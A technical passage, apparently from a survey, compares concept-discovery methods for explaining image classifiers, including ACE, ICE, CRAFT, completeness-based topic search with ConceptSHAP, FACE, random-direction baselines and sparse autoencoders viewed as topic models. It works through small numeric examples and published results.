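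ACE ranks the clusters by TCAV score, which is the proportion of the class's images for which pushing the activations slightly towards the cluster would raise the class score. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, asphalt recurred in nearly every photo of a police van but did not matter to the class score, while the lettering "Police" did. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, which looks like the safer cue to a person. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photos that the researchers inspected. They also pasted examples from a class's four top-ranked clusters at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, so those examples were often sufficient without any sensible arrangement.

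ACE has two weaknesses when it comes to finding patterns shared across classes. It assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, so a patch of grass with a paw in it must count as either grass or paw. ACE also discards patterns that are rare within a class. The ACE paper's example is grass that appears in a single photo of a police van. But a pattern that appears in one of 50 photos in each of 1,000 classes appears in 1,000 photos altogether, and ACE would discard it from every class.

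ICE, introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), replaces clustering with NMF. It factorises the patch vectors of one class's images at the last convolutional layer. NMF gives each patch a graded weight on every topic, and multiplying Z by D recovers an approximation of the activations. One can run that approximation through the rest of the network to measure how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 topics per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was a close second, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more topics, predicting from the PCA or NMF approximations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

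In many networks, the last convolutional layer is followed only by averaging over positions and one linear step. A topic's exact effect on a class score can then be computed by multiplying the topic's channel values by the class's channel weights and adding the products. Kůr and colleagues show that these effects, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score computed from the rebuilt activations. Suppose the network in the three-channel example has the weights (1, 0.5, −1) for "rabbit" and (−1, 0.5, 1) for "bobcat".

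| Topic | Effect on rabbit score | Effect on bobcat score |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 2 |
| Rabbit head | 2 | −2 |
| Bobcat head | −3 | 3 |

Grass is equally active in both classes but affects only one of the scores, and we can't tell this from its activity alone. If grass instead added 2 to both scores, it would not affect the network's choice between the two animals, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

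*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes random crops of images, averages the activations over each crop, and applies NMF to the averages. It selects images by the class the network predicts rather than their correct label, so the data includes images that the network misclassified. If a topic is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises an earlier layer on those crops alone, which may split the topic into clearer parts. Fel and colleagues argue that the choice of layer matters because late layers merge patterns that belong to the same class. They also object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different topics. This objection seems wrong, since ICE gives every position its own row and applies the same topics to all rows.

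For "chain saw", CRAFT found topics that looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. At least three of these must occur in many other classes, but fitting topics to one class cannot reveal that. The limitation is more serious in the paper's leading example, a photo of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. CRAFT attributed the mistake to "dirt" and "ski pants", and Fel and colleagues conclude that the network detected ski pants instead of a spacesuit. But the topics came from images that the network classified as shovels, so they probably included none for spacesuits. The closest available topic may have been "ski pants", which people wear when clearing snow.

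The three-channel example has the same problem. The best fit to a bobcat's head using only the two rabbit-photo topics is 0.67 of grass plus 0.63 of rabbit head, which gives (1.9, 1.3, 1.3) instead of (1, 0, 4). This fit misses more than half of the squared activation and includes two topics that are not present. Per-class topics are therefore risky for explaining errors, which are what people most want explained. Checking how well the topics rebuild the particular image's activations would at least expose the problem.

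### Topics common to fifty animals

Yeh and colleagues made the best-known case for pooling. They analysed an Inception-V3 classifier on photos of 50 kinds of animal, choosing topics from which they could recover the network's decisions. A fit to 26,905 training images produced 70 topics. They removed one topic from each pair with a cosine similarity above 0.95, which eliminated 17 and left 53. Pooling can therefore still find nearly the same pattern more than once.

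Several of the remaining topics were important for more than one animal:

| Topic | What its closest patches show | Classes for which it was important |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Grass texture | Squirrel, rabbit, bobcat |
| 8 | Oval head with large, round, black eyes | Rabbit, squirrel, weasel |
| 46 | More rectangular head | Bobcat, lion, leopard, tiger, antelope, gorilla |

A topic is "important" for a class if it added to the accuracy that Yeh and colleagues could recover for that class. This is stronger evidence than the topic being active in several classes, but it doesn't directly test what happens when the topic changes inside the network. The two head topics suggest that the network sorts animals partly by head shape. Separate fits for rabbits and weasels could reveal this only if someone matched the topics afterwards, which is a good reason to pool classes. The descriptions of these two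 topics are less settled than the table suggests. In their appendix, Yeh and colleagues call topic 46 the front face of cat-like animals, which fits the lion and tiger but not the antelope or gorilla.

Classes also share individual filters. In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas combined the two approaches by looking for groups of filters that often respond together within a class, then counting how often the same groups appeared across all classes. In ResNet-50, filters 1583 and 1634 responded together in Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. Another group linked artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees, and a group that mostly responded to fish also included two patches from ambulances. The dog group is unsurprising, but the other two are more informative because an analyst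 would be unlikely to think of comparing classes as different as fish and ambulances.

Meynen and colleagues also switched off the filters they had linked to each class. Switching off about ten filters per class lowered VGG-16's average accuracy on the affected class from 71.6% to 45.7%, while switching off ten random filters made almost no difference. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less, from 76.1% to 68.6%. These tests show that the filters matter to individual classes, but not that a group found in several classes affects them all in the same way.

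### The argument for separate topics

In *Class-Specific Simplex-Latent Dirichlet Allocation for Image Classification* (2013), Dixit, Rasiwasia and Vasconcelos found that class labels hardly influenced the topics in versions of LDA that use the labels while learning one set of topics for all classes. This finding is the clearest argument against pooling, and it predates all of these methods.

The reason is visible in the equations. In one such model, each class has its own Dirichlet values α, and the estimate of topic k's share of an image depends on

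γₖ = αₖ + Σₙ φₙₖ

where φₙₖ is the probability that visual word n belongs to topic k. The sum grows with the number of words, while α stays the same size. With 30 topics, every α equal to 1 and 1,000 visual words in the image, the label's part is 30 out of 1,030. A second model, which predicts the label from the topics, has the same defect, because the label's influence on each word is divided by the number of words. Dixit and colleagues concluded that such topics are much more likely to capture regularities common to all images than anything specific to the classes. When they cut the link to the labels altogether while learning topics for 13 kinds of scene, classification was no worse.

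Their remedy was a separate LDA for every class. The table compares the accuracy of four models on two collections of photos.

| Model | 15 scene classes | 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared topics, label sets α | 65.5% | 34.3% |
| Shared topics, label predicted from topics | 70.9% | 39.2% |
| One distribution of words per class, no topics | 74.9% | 43.2% |
| Separate topics for each class | 76.6% | 46.0% |

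The third row is the strongest evidence against pooling, since a model with no topics beat both models with shared topics. Separate topics added a few points to the no-topic result because they described the variety within a class. For bocce, a bowling game, they distinguished play indoors, in sunshine, under cloud and on a beach.

This finding may not fully carry over to neural networks. These models worked on visual words from local descriptors, which had no information about the classes. The late layers of a classifier are trained to separate the classes, so even topics fitted without labels start from class-related material. Dixit and colleagues also wanted accurate classification. A topic that occurs everywhere is a poor feature for that, but it may still be a true description of what a layer contains. Shared topics also did nearly as well as separate ones when a standard classifier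 was given the word counts within each topic, reaching 76.7% on the 15 scenes compared with 78.2%.

The argument is still a real objection to a pooled NMF. Squared error doesn't depend on the labels, so a small pooled set will favour whatever fills the most patches, as the two-topic fit favoured grass over the difference between the heads. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by selecting topics that help recover the model's decisions. Running ICE with ten topics for each of 1,000 classes also avoids it, but produces 10,000 topics with an unknown number of duplicates.

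### One dictionary for many classes

Pooled factorisation of activations goes back at least to *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2018). Saini and Papalexakis hoped to find shapes common to several handwritten digits, such as the round parts of 0, 6 and 9. They factorised the pixels and the activations of two layers together, using the same image weights for all three. They found neurons that responded to 9, 1 and 6 alike, but the network had been trained on the digits one class after another and was only 9% accurate, so the overlap may reflect its poor training. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2020) applied a similar method to a network with 100 classes and summarised each topic by the three or four classes in which it was most active.

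Some pooled sets have since become much larger. For example, the 18,432 visual words of Han and colleagues form one dictionary for every kind of photo. A dictionary of that size can hold both common textures and the details of particular classes, so it is much less likely to blur them together. However, it may also split one pattern into many entries.

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) used NMF with a small number of topics to factorise image patches from all the classes of a dataset together. They then trained a new classifier that works from the patches matching each topic. On the skin-lesion collection PH2, it reached an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) while using about two of its ten topics per image. This suggests that a small set of topics shared across classes can be enough for a narrow task. However, the new classifier replaces the network's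 final layers, so its use of a topic is not evidence that the original network used it.

To choose the number of topics, they tested each candidate from 6 to 16. For each topic, they took the 10% of patches where it was strongest and calculated what fraction came from its leading class. They favoured numbers of topics with a higher average fraction. Each of their datasets had two classes, so a topic spread evenly over both would score 0.5 and one confined to a single class would score 1. They fitted the topics to both classes together, but this selection rule favours topics that are not shared. The rule makes sense for telling melanomas from moles, but it would be wrong for finding common patterns. Reports of how many topics classes share are hard to compare unless they state such choices.

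### When the shared pattern is a background

Grass is the hardest case for both approaches. Yeh and colleagues attribute topic 7 to squirrels, rabbits and bobcats all appearing in prairie, and they consider shared topics useful for interpreting the model. Other topics they list show sky or ocean, sandy ground and a grey surface like asphalt. The ACE paper's definition of importance is stricter, treating the object as necessary for a correct prediction but not the background colour. It is reasonable to want a classifier to work this way, but the basketball jerseys show that we shouldn't assume it does.

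A topic can be both informative and spurious. Suppose grass appears in 60% of the photos of those three animals and in 10% of the photos of the other 47, and every animal has the same number of photos. Seeing grass then raises the probability that the animal is one of the three from 6% to 28%. Grass doesn't help distinguish rabbits from bobcats, but their heads do. A network trained to use grass in these photos would be more accurate on test photos from the same collection, but also more likely to misclassify a rabbit on a beach.

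Fitting each class separately still picks up backgrounds. The bocce topics were mostly settings, and CRAFT found vegetation for chain saws and dirt for shovels. A per-class fit can also make a background look more distinctive than it is, because an analyst looking only at the "rabbit" results can't see that squirrels have the same grass. A pooled topic gives grass one definition for all 50 animals, so the analyst can list its effect on every class score and see which classes depend on it.

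Testing whether the dependence is harmful requires photos of the animal outside its usual background. One can compare accuracy on rabbits with high and low grass scores, but photos without grass may differ in other ways, such as being taken indoors. Removing the grass topic from the activations of the same photo gives a cleaner comparison. If the rabbit score drops sharply even though the head is in plain view, the network is relying on the grass. That might be tolerable for a wildlife camera fixed on a prairie, but it would be a fault when sorting people's pet photos.

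## Topics sufficient to reproduce the network's decisions

A pooled fit can lose information that the later layers need. In the three-channel example, the pooled fit with two topics rebuilt the rabbit's head as (1.4, 0, 2.1). With the class weights used there, the head's effect on the rabbit score falls from 2 to −0.7, and its effect on the bobcat score rises from −2 to 0.7. The network would then classify the rabbit as a bobcat. Yeh and colleagues guard against this by searching for topics from which the rest of the network can still produce the right answer.

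### The method step by step

The trained network stays fixed throughout.

1. Split the network at one layer. The first part turns an image into T patch vectors of d numbers each, such as 49 vectors of 512 for the last block of VGG-16. The second part, h, turns those vectors into class probabilities.
2. Scale each patch vector to length one and score it against m topics. A topic is a direction in the layer, written as a list of d numbers that also has length one. The score is the inner product: multiply the two lists channel by channel and add the results.
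3. Set every score below a threshold β to zero. A low score means only that the patch is unlike the topic, and its exact value carries no further meaning.
4. Rescale each patch's m scores so that their squares add up to one, and join the lists for all the patches. The image is now a list of T·m numbers.
5. Feed this list to a map g, which outputs a full set of T·d activations. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units.
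6. Run h on these activations and read off the class.

Suppose the topics are the directions of grass, rabbit head and bobcat head. The grass patch (0, 2, 1) then scores 1 for grass, 0.14 for rabbit head and 0.43 for bobcat head, which uses the third channel as grass does. Setting scores below 0.2 to zero gives 1, 0 and 0.43, and rescaling gives 0.92, 0 and 0.40. g receives only these three numbers about the patch.

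Gradient descent trains the topics and g together to raise the probability that h gives to the correct class. Yeh and colleagues choose the layer by starting from the one closest to the output and moving back until the user is satisfied. Earlier layers give more specific patterns in smaller regions.

### Completeness

Completeness compares the accuracy that the topic scores can support with the accuracy of the untouched network:

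η = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) is correct] − r) / (P[f(x) is correct] − r)

Here v(x) is the list of topic scores for image x, f is the whole network and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are 50 classes, so r is 0.02. If the network is right on 90% of validation images, and on 81% when it has only the topic scores, completeness is (0.81 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.90. The correction for random guessing matters more when there are few classes. With two classes, r is 0.5 and the same accuracies would give 0.775.

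Kůr and colleagues note that the formula compares answers with the correct labels rather than with the network's own outputs. If the network is wrong on 10% of the images and the rebuilt version is wrong on a different 10%, the set of topics can have a completeness of 1 even though the two versions disagree on 20% of the images.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of topics and doesn't divide neatly among them. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has m inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1 (the XOR function). If each input is a topic, all m topics together have a completeness of 1. Removing any one drops completeness to 0, because the others give no information about whether the total is odd. The TCAV scores that ACE uses to rank its clusters could miss all of these topics, because changing one input from 0 to 1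 raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the rest.

### How far the analogy with topic models goes

Yeh and colleagues compare their search to fitting a supervised topic model, which learns topics and a rule for predicting a document's label at the same time. Each patch x_t leads to a topic assignment z_t, and the assignments together determine the label y. Adding up the label's probability over every possible assignment would be slow, so they put in the expected assignment instead:

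log P(y | x) ≈ log P(y | E[z | x])

The topic scores v(x) play the part of E[z | x], and h(g(v(x))) supplies the probability of the label.

The analogy with LDA is loose. LDA models topics as generating the words, but Yeh and colleagues' method derives its topics from the patches and does not model how the patches are generated. Its topics are directions, which may have negative entries, rather than distributions over words, and a patch's scores are not probabilities.

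The class labels also influence which topics the method finds. It is "unsupervised" only in that nobody has to label concepts. In the shared topic models that Dixit and colleagues criticised, a single label was modelled alongside perhaps a thousand visual words, which diluted its influence. Here the main objective has no term for describing the patches, so this dilution doesn't occur. A pattern that recurs in every class but doesn't help separate them may never become a topic.

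### Keeping the topics readable

Accuracy alone might produce directions that no actual patch resembles. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, an extra term that the search also tries to make large:

R = λ₁ · Σₖ Σ_{a ∈ Tₖ} (a · cₖ) / (mK) − λ₂ · Σ_{j≠k} (cⱼ · cₖ) / (m(m − 1))

Tₖ is the set of the K training patches closest to topic cₖ. The first term is the average similarity between topics and their closest patches, so it pulls each topic towards a group of patches that the network represents similarly. The second term is the average similarity between different topics, and subtracting it pushes them apart. K also roughly sets how common a pattern has to be. Yeh and colleagues use half the average number of images per class, which is about 269 for their animal photos.

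The second term did not keep the animal topics apart, since 17 of the 70 were near-duplicates. This is probably because it averages over 4,830 ordered pairs of topics. If one topic becomes a duplicate of a previously unrelated one, the average rises by only 2/4,830, or 0.0004. If the same change raises the topic's similarity to its closest patches from 0.8 to 0.9, the first term improves by 0.1/70, or 0.0014. The two terms had equal weight, so the duplicate would improve the overall objective.

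In the animal experiment, Yeh and colleagues set both weights to 10, a hundred times their value in the simpler experiments, because the deeper network was harder to fit. Completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights between 2 and 20. They recommend choosing large weights that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95.

### ConceptSHAP

To measure how much each topic matters, Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness of the set among its members. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is the Shapley value from game theory:

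sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of topics that leaves out topic i. It equals the average rise in completeness when topic i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the topics one at a time. For example, if grass alone has a completeness of 0.3, heads alone 0.6 and both together 0.8, grass adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The share for heads is 0.55. In the XOR example, only the last topic added raises completeness, so each topic has a share of 1/m.

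This is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable topics have equal shares, a topic that never changes completeness has a share of zero, and shares combine in the same way as the completeness scores they come from. Because interchangeable topics have equal shares, if the search finds a pattern twice, the two copies split its share and each looks less important than the pattern is. Removing duplicates first, as Yeh and colleagues did, prevents this. Their 53 remaining topics have about nine quadrillion subsets, so they estimate the shares by regression.

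The per-class version measures completeness on the validation images of one class, using the same g. The average of a topic's per-class scores, weighted by the number of images, is its overall score. The denominator still uses the network's accuracy on all classes, so an easy class with 99% recovered accuracy would have a completeness of (0.99 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.10. Scores are therefore easier to compare within a class than between classes.

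### Shapes and animals

Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images for which they knew the right topics. Each of 15 shapes had a 50% chance of appearing in an image, in a random colour and position. The network answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the answers depended on only five of the shapes. One question was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

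Each method produced five topics. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each topic and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so every method had eight judges.

| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common one, out of 5 | Automatic alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, on square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
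| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The alignment score measures how accurately a cut-off on the best-matching topic separates images that contain a shape from images that do not. The students largely agreed under every method, so the other methods' topics were mostly readable. But those topics often repeated a shape or showed one that the network didn't need.

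The comparison favours a method that uses the labels, because k-means and PCA cannot directly identify which five shapes matter. They still did much better than picking five different shapes at random, which would give 1.7 correct ones on average, presumably because the trained network responds more strongly to the shapes it needs. ACE did worst even though it used class information, choosing five of 15 clusters by TCAV score. This would be expected if TCAV scores miss XOR-like relationships.

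The animal experiment had no known correct topics to compare the results against. The Inception-V3 network was 90% accurate, and the method's topics had higher completeness than those from ACE, k-means or PCA. Besides grass and heads, the topics included ears common to several animals and a wolf-like face in two colours. For each class, Yeh and colleagues displayed the three topics with the highest ConceptSHAP among those whose closest patches had a similarity to the topic above 0.8. This filter makes the pictures easier to read, but it hides any topic that was important but incoherent, which they consider a possible sign that the network's decisions are hard to explain.

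### What a flexible map can hide

High completeness shows that information about the class survives in the topic scores. It doesn't follow that the network uses those topics.

The simplest case makes this clear. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a closed form for the accuracy term in completeness when there is one topic c, either present (+1) or absent (−1), and the network's answer f is also +1 or −1:

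S = ½ + ½ · Σ_ℓ |E[f | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ)

S is the accuracy of predicting the network's answers by giving its most common answer for each value of the topic. Suppose a network recognises rabbits only by their heads, and half of the photos contain grass. If the network answers "rabbit" for 90% of the photos with grass and 10% of those without, then S is 0.9. With chance at 0.5, the completeness of grass is 0.8, even though removing grass from the activations would not change the network's answers.

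Yeh and colleagues partly address this problem by sending the output of g through the network's own h instead of training a new classifier, so the score depends on the model under study. This is a weak restriction when g is a neural network, because g could compute the class from the topic scores and then output standard activations for that class, such as those of an average rabbit. h would classify these correctly whatever patterns it normally relies on. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, confirm that in practice g comes from a flexible family of functions such as deep networks.

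High completeness is also not rare. *CEBaB* (2022) used a g of the same size on several text models and found completeness above 0.9 in all of them, using just four annotated concepts in restaurant reviews: ambiance, food, service and noise. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how complete a set of meaningless directions would be.

### Random directions

The best evidence on meaningless directions comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict a class from a list of concept scores. Post-hoc models keep a trained network frozen, project its activations onto concept directions and train a new classifier on the resulting scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of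 random directions until it approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

They also prove that this can happen exactly. If all the activations lie in a flat subspace of r dimensions, then r random directions are almost certain to preserve everything. The rabbit photos from the three-channel example show why. Every mixture of grass and rabbit head has the form (3b, 2a, a + b), with a parts grass and b parts head. Score it against two arbitrary directions, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1):

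s₁ = 2a + 3b and s₂ = 3a + b

Then a = (3s₂ − s₁)/7 and b = (3s₁ − 2s₂)/7. The two scores together recover the patch exactly, even though neither direction resembles grass or a head.

This result bears directly on completeness because the proof supplies a possible g, a formula that rebuilds the activations from the scores. The original classifier then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations. The proof does not account for the zeroing step in the 2019 method, which can destroy information, but the 2022 definition by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar uses plain inner products with no threshold. Real activations do not lie in an exactly flat subspace, so recovery will usually be approximate.

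Wang and Paschke (2026) give figures for several collections in *Concept Flow Models*. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which describes each image by 512 numbers and can turn any phrase into a direction. They compared random dictionary phrases with phrases a language model wrote for the task. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracies using the completeness formula.

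| Collection | Phrases | Accuracy, random phrases | Accuracy, relevant phrases | Accuracy, all 512 numbers | Score, random | Score, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 200 bird species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 0.73 | 0.91 |

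These are not true completeness scores, because Wang and Paschke trained a new classifier instead of a g followed by h. They do show that a score of about 0.9 can mean very little, since irrelevant phrases reach 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Relevant phrases clearly help only on the birds, so the gap between the scores for relevant and irrelevant phrases is more informative than either score alone.

A trained readout can hide errors in the concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues learned concept directions from one kind of image and applied them to another kind, artificial images whose true concepts they knew. A classifier trained on the resulting scores was 100% accurate, but one that applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes directly to the scores was 21% accurate.

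*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related check that shuffles the concept labels across the training images. One popular type of bottleneck model remained almost as accurate, because its classifier could infer the class from continuous concept scores. The accuracy of models with strict yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance. Yeh and colleagues' topic scores are continuous too, so one could test them by reducing each score to "present" or "absent" before passing it to g.

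When Yeh and colleagues dropped the accuracy objective and fitted topics with the regulariser alone, completeness was much lower. This is some evidence that even a flexible g can't achieve high completeness with just any set of directions. But the regulariser may place several topics on the same pattern, making some redundant, while random directions tend to spread out. Random directions would be a harder baseline to beat, and Yeh and colleagues did not include them. A fair test would use the same layer, number of topics and g.

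### Tying a factorisation to the predictions

One way to limit what g can hide is to do without it. *FACE* keeps the plain decoder of non-negative matrix factorisation, A ≈ ZD, and adds a penalty if the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions:

minimise ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(ZD))

The KL divergence penalty is zero if the two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Because the target is the network's prediction and not the correct label, the topics also have to reproduce the network's mistakes. The absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL).

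The *FACE* experiments fitted 25 topics to each class. The results below are for ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34. The last two columns give scores for removing the topics and for adding them back, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
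| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

ICE rebuilds the activations most accurately but the predictions least accurately, so a small reconstruction error doesn't reliably show that the topics preserve the network's decisions. For some classes, the methods differ greatly. On photos of trains that the network had classified perfectly, the activations rebuilt by CRAFT gave the right answer only 40% of the time, compared with 100% for FACE. But a KL divergence of 0.220 only limits the total change in class probabilities to 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could move from some classes to others. On a four-class face dataset, the divergence was only 0.021, which gives a limit of about 0.2.

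The topics can change as well as the scores. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur on the body first. *FACE* presents its ranking as closer to the network's reasoning, and the deletion results partly support this. But those results are not fully independent evidence, because the method was fitted to preserve the predictions that deletion then disrupts. The best λ varied between datasets, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. *FACE* does not study whether people understand the new topics, and the method works on one class at a time.

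### What accurate reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues prove a general relationship between rebuilding a layer and preserving its outputs. For any topics with a decoder,

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Reconstruction, fidelity and completeness errors are all root-mean-square errors. Reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Fidelity error is the distance between the outputs that h computes from each. Completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the topic scores could achieve in reproducing the network's outputs. Yeh and colleagues' formula uses the correct labels instead of those outputs.

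The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and then running h is one of the allowed functions, so the best allowed function does at least as well. The second requires h to be Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two sets of activations by more than a factor of L. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the fidelity error is at most 0.2.

This doesn't contradict the *FACE* results, because L can be large. A small error in a direction to which h is very sensitive may affect the prediction more than a larger error elsewhere. On a ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

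They also looked for functions of the topic scores that would work better than the plain decoder followed by h, but the best ones reduced the output error by at most 9%. This is some reassurance about flexible maps, since there was little hidden information they could exploit. But the tests used at most 50 topics for 1,000 classes, and much of the output was lost with or without a flexible map. A flexible map might gain more where completeness is high.

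The theorem does not resolve the objection about random directions, because it holds for every set of topics. If random directions rebuild the layer accurately, they are complete as well. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover meaning. The bounds also do not hold in reverse, and low completeness error doesn't imply that the topics rebuild the layer or that h depends on them.

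### Changing the topics instead of decoding them

Recent evaluations put more weight on the effect of removing or adding topics. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for bottleneck models, ranks concepts by how much the score of the correct class changes when each is masked, then deletes or inserts them in that order. A model does well if a few concepts account for most of its accuracy. Random directions would probably do worse on this test than on Yeh and colleagues' formula, because each direction contains only a small part of the information. In a bottleneck model, though, the prediction has to pass through the concepts, so deleting one directly tests whether the model uses it. Testing topics fitted to an existing network requires editing the network's activations or its input.

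In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues edited the input to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four topics had a completeness of 0.97 for this network. They added five phrases close to one of the topics to every test review and measured the average score, where lower scores are more negative. The average was 0.516 before the edit.

| Topic | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
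|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, too | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four topics moved the score in the expected direction, although a phrase containing "awful" would probably lower it whether or not it lay near a learned topic. Topic 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP but lowered the score by only 0.152, compared with 0.413 for topic 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that topic 2 helps to identify mildly negative reviews that topic 1 misses. If so, a topic's share of completeness depends partly on what the other topics leave unexplained, and it doesn't measure how much the network's output changes with the topic.

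## Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need the class labels that Yeh and colleagues' search for topics depends on. Like matrix factorisation, it learns directions that can be combined to reconstruct the activations, but it usually learns thousands of them and uses only a small fraction for any one vector. Girrbach and Akata argue that an SAE is a topic model because its standard training loss follows from a continuous version of LDA.

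### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, which stays fixed. For an activation vector x, such as a patch vector, it computes

a = ReLU(E(x − b))

x̂ = Wa + b

The encoder E turns the vector into one score for each entry in a dictionary, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The dictionary entries, usually called features, are the columns of W. Each feature is a direction in the layer, like an NMF topic. The decoder sums the columns, each multiplied by its weight in a, and adds a learned offset b, which is typically close to the average vector. Girrbach and Akata's largest image SAE has 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers, with about 32 features active per image.

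Training adjusts E, W and b to minimise the following loss, summed over many vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The L1 penalty, ‖a‖₁, is the sum of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose x − b is exactly 2 times a feature of length one, and λ is 0.6. The loss for a weight a is then (2 − a)² + 0.6a, which is lowest at a = 1.7. If x − b is only 0.2 times the feature, the loss is lowest at a = 0. The penalty therefore removes weak matches and shrinks strong ones. The columns need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the weights.

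*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes SAEs, clustering and NMF as the same factorisation, A ≈ ZD, under different constraints. Clustering allows one non-zero weight per vector, and NMF forbids negative numbers in both matrices. An SAE allows only a few non-zero weights per vector, and its encoder must produce them. The paper also notes that many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so small changes in training can produce different features.

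### From words to pushes

Girrbach and Akata keep the structure of LDA but replace words with small shifts in embedding space. An embedding is the vector a network uses to represent a whole image or text.

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Draw θ from a Dirichlet distribution | The same |
| Length | Draw the number of words | Draw the number of pushes, which averages ρ |
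| Topic | Draw a topic for each word from θ | Draw a topic for each push from θ |
| Content | Draw a word from the topic's distribution | Draw a direction close to the topic's own direction μ, and a strength |
| Result | Count the words | Add up the pushes, plus some noise |

In the three-channel example, the direction of grass is (0, 2, 1) and that of rabbit head is (3, 0, 1). An image with the mixture (0.75, 0.25) and 40 pushes of average strength 0.1 has an expected embedding of 40 × 0.1 × [0.75 · (0, 2, 1) + 0.25 · (3, 0, 1)], or (3, 6, 4). The expected embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, just as LDA's expected word counts are a weighted sum of topic distributions. The strengths have no counterpart in LDA, but without them a finite set of topics could not cover the whole space.

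### Deriving the loss

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- **Many small contributions.** The number of pushes grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that their total stays finite.
- **Concentrated directions.** Every push for a topic points exactly along that topic's direction.
- **Independent topics.** Once the mixture is known, the total strength of one topic gives no information about the total strength of another.

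The strengths come from a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities. Its density at s is proportional to s^(shape − 1) · e^(−rate · s), where shape and rate are its parameters.

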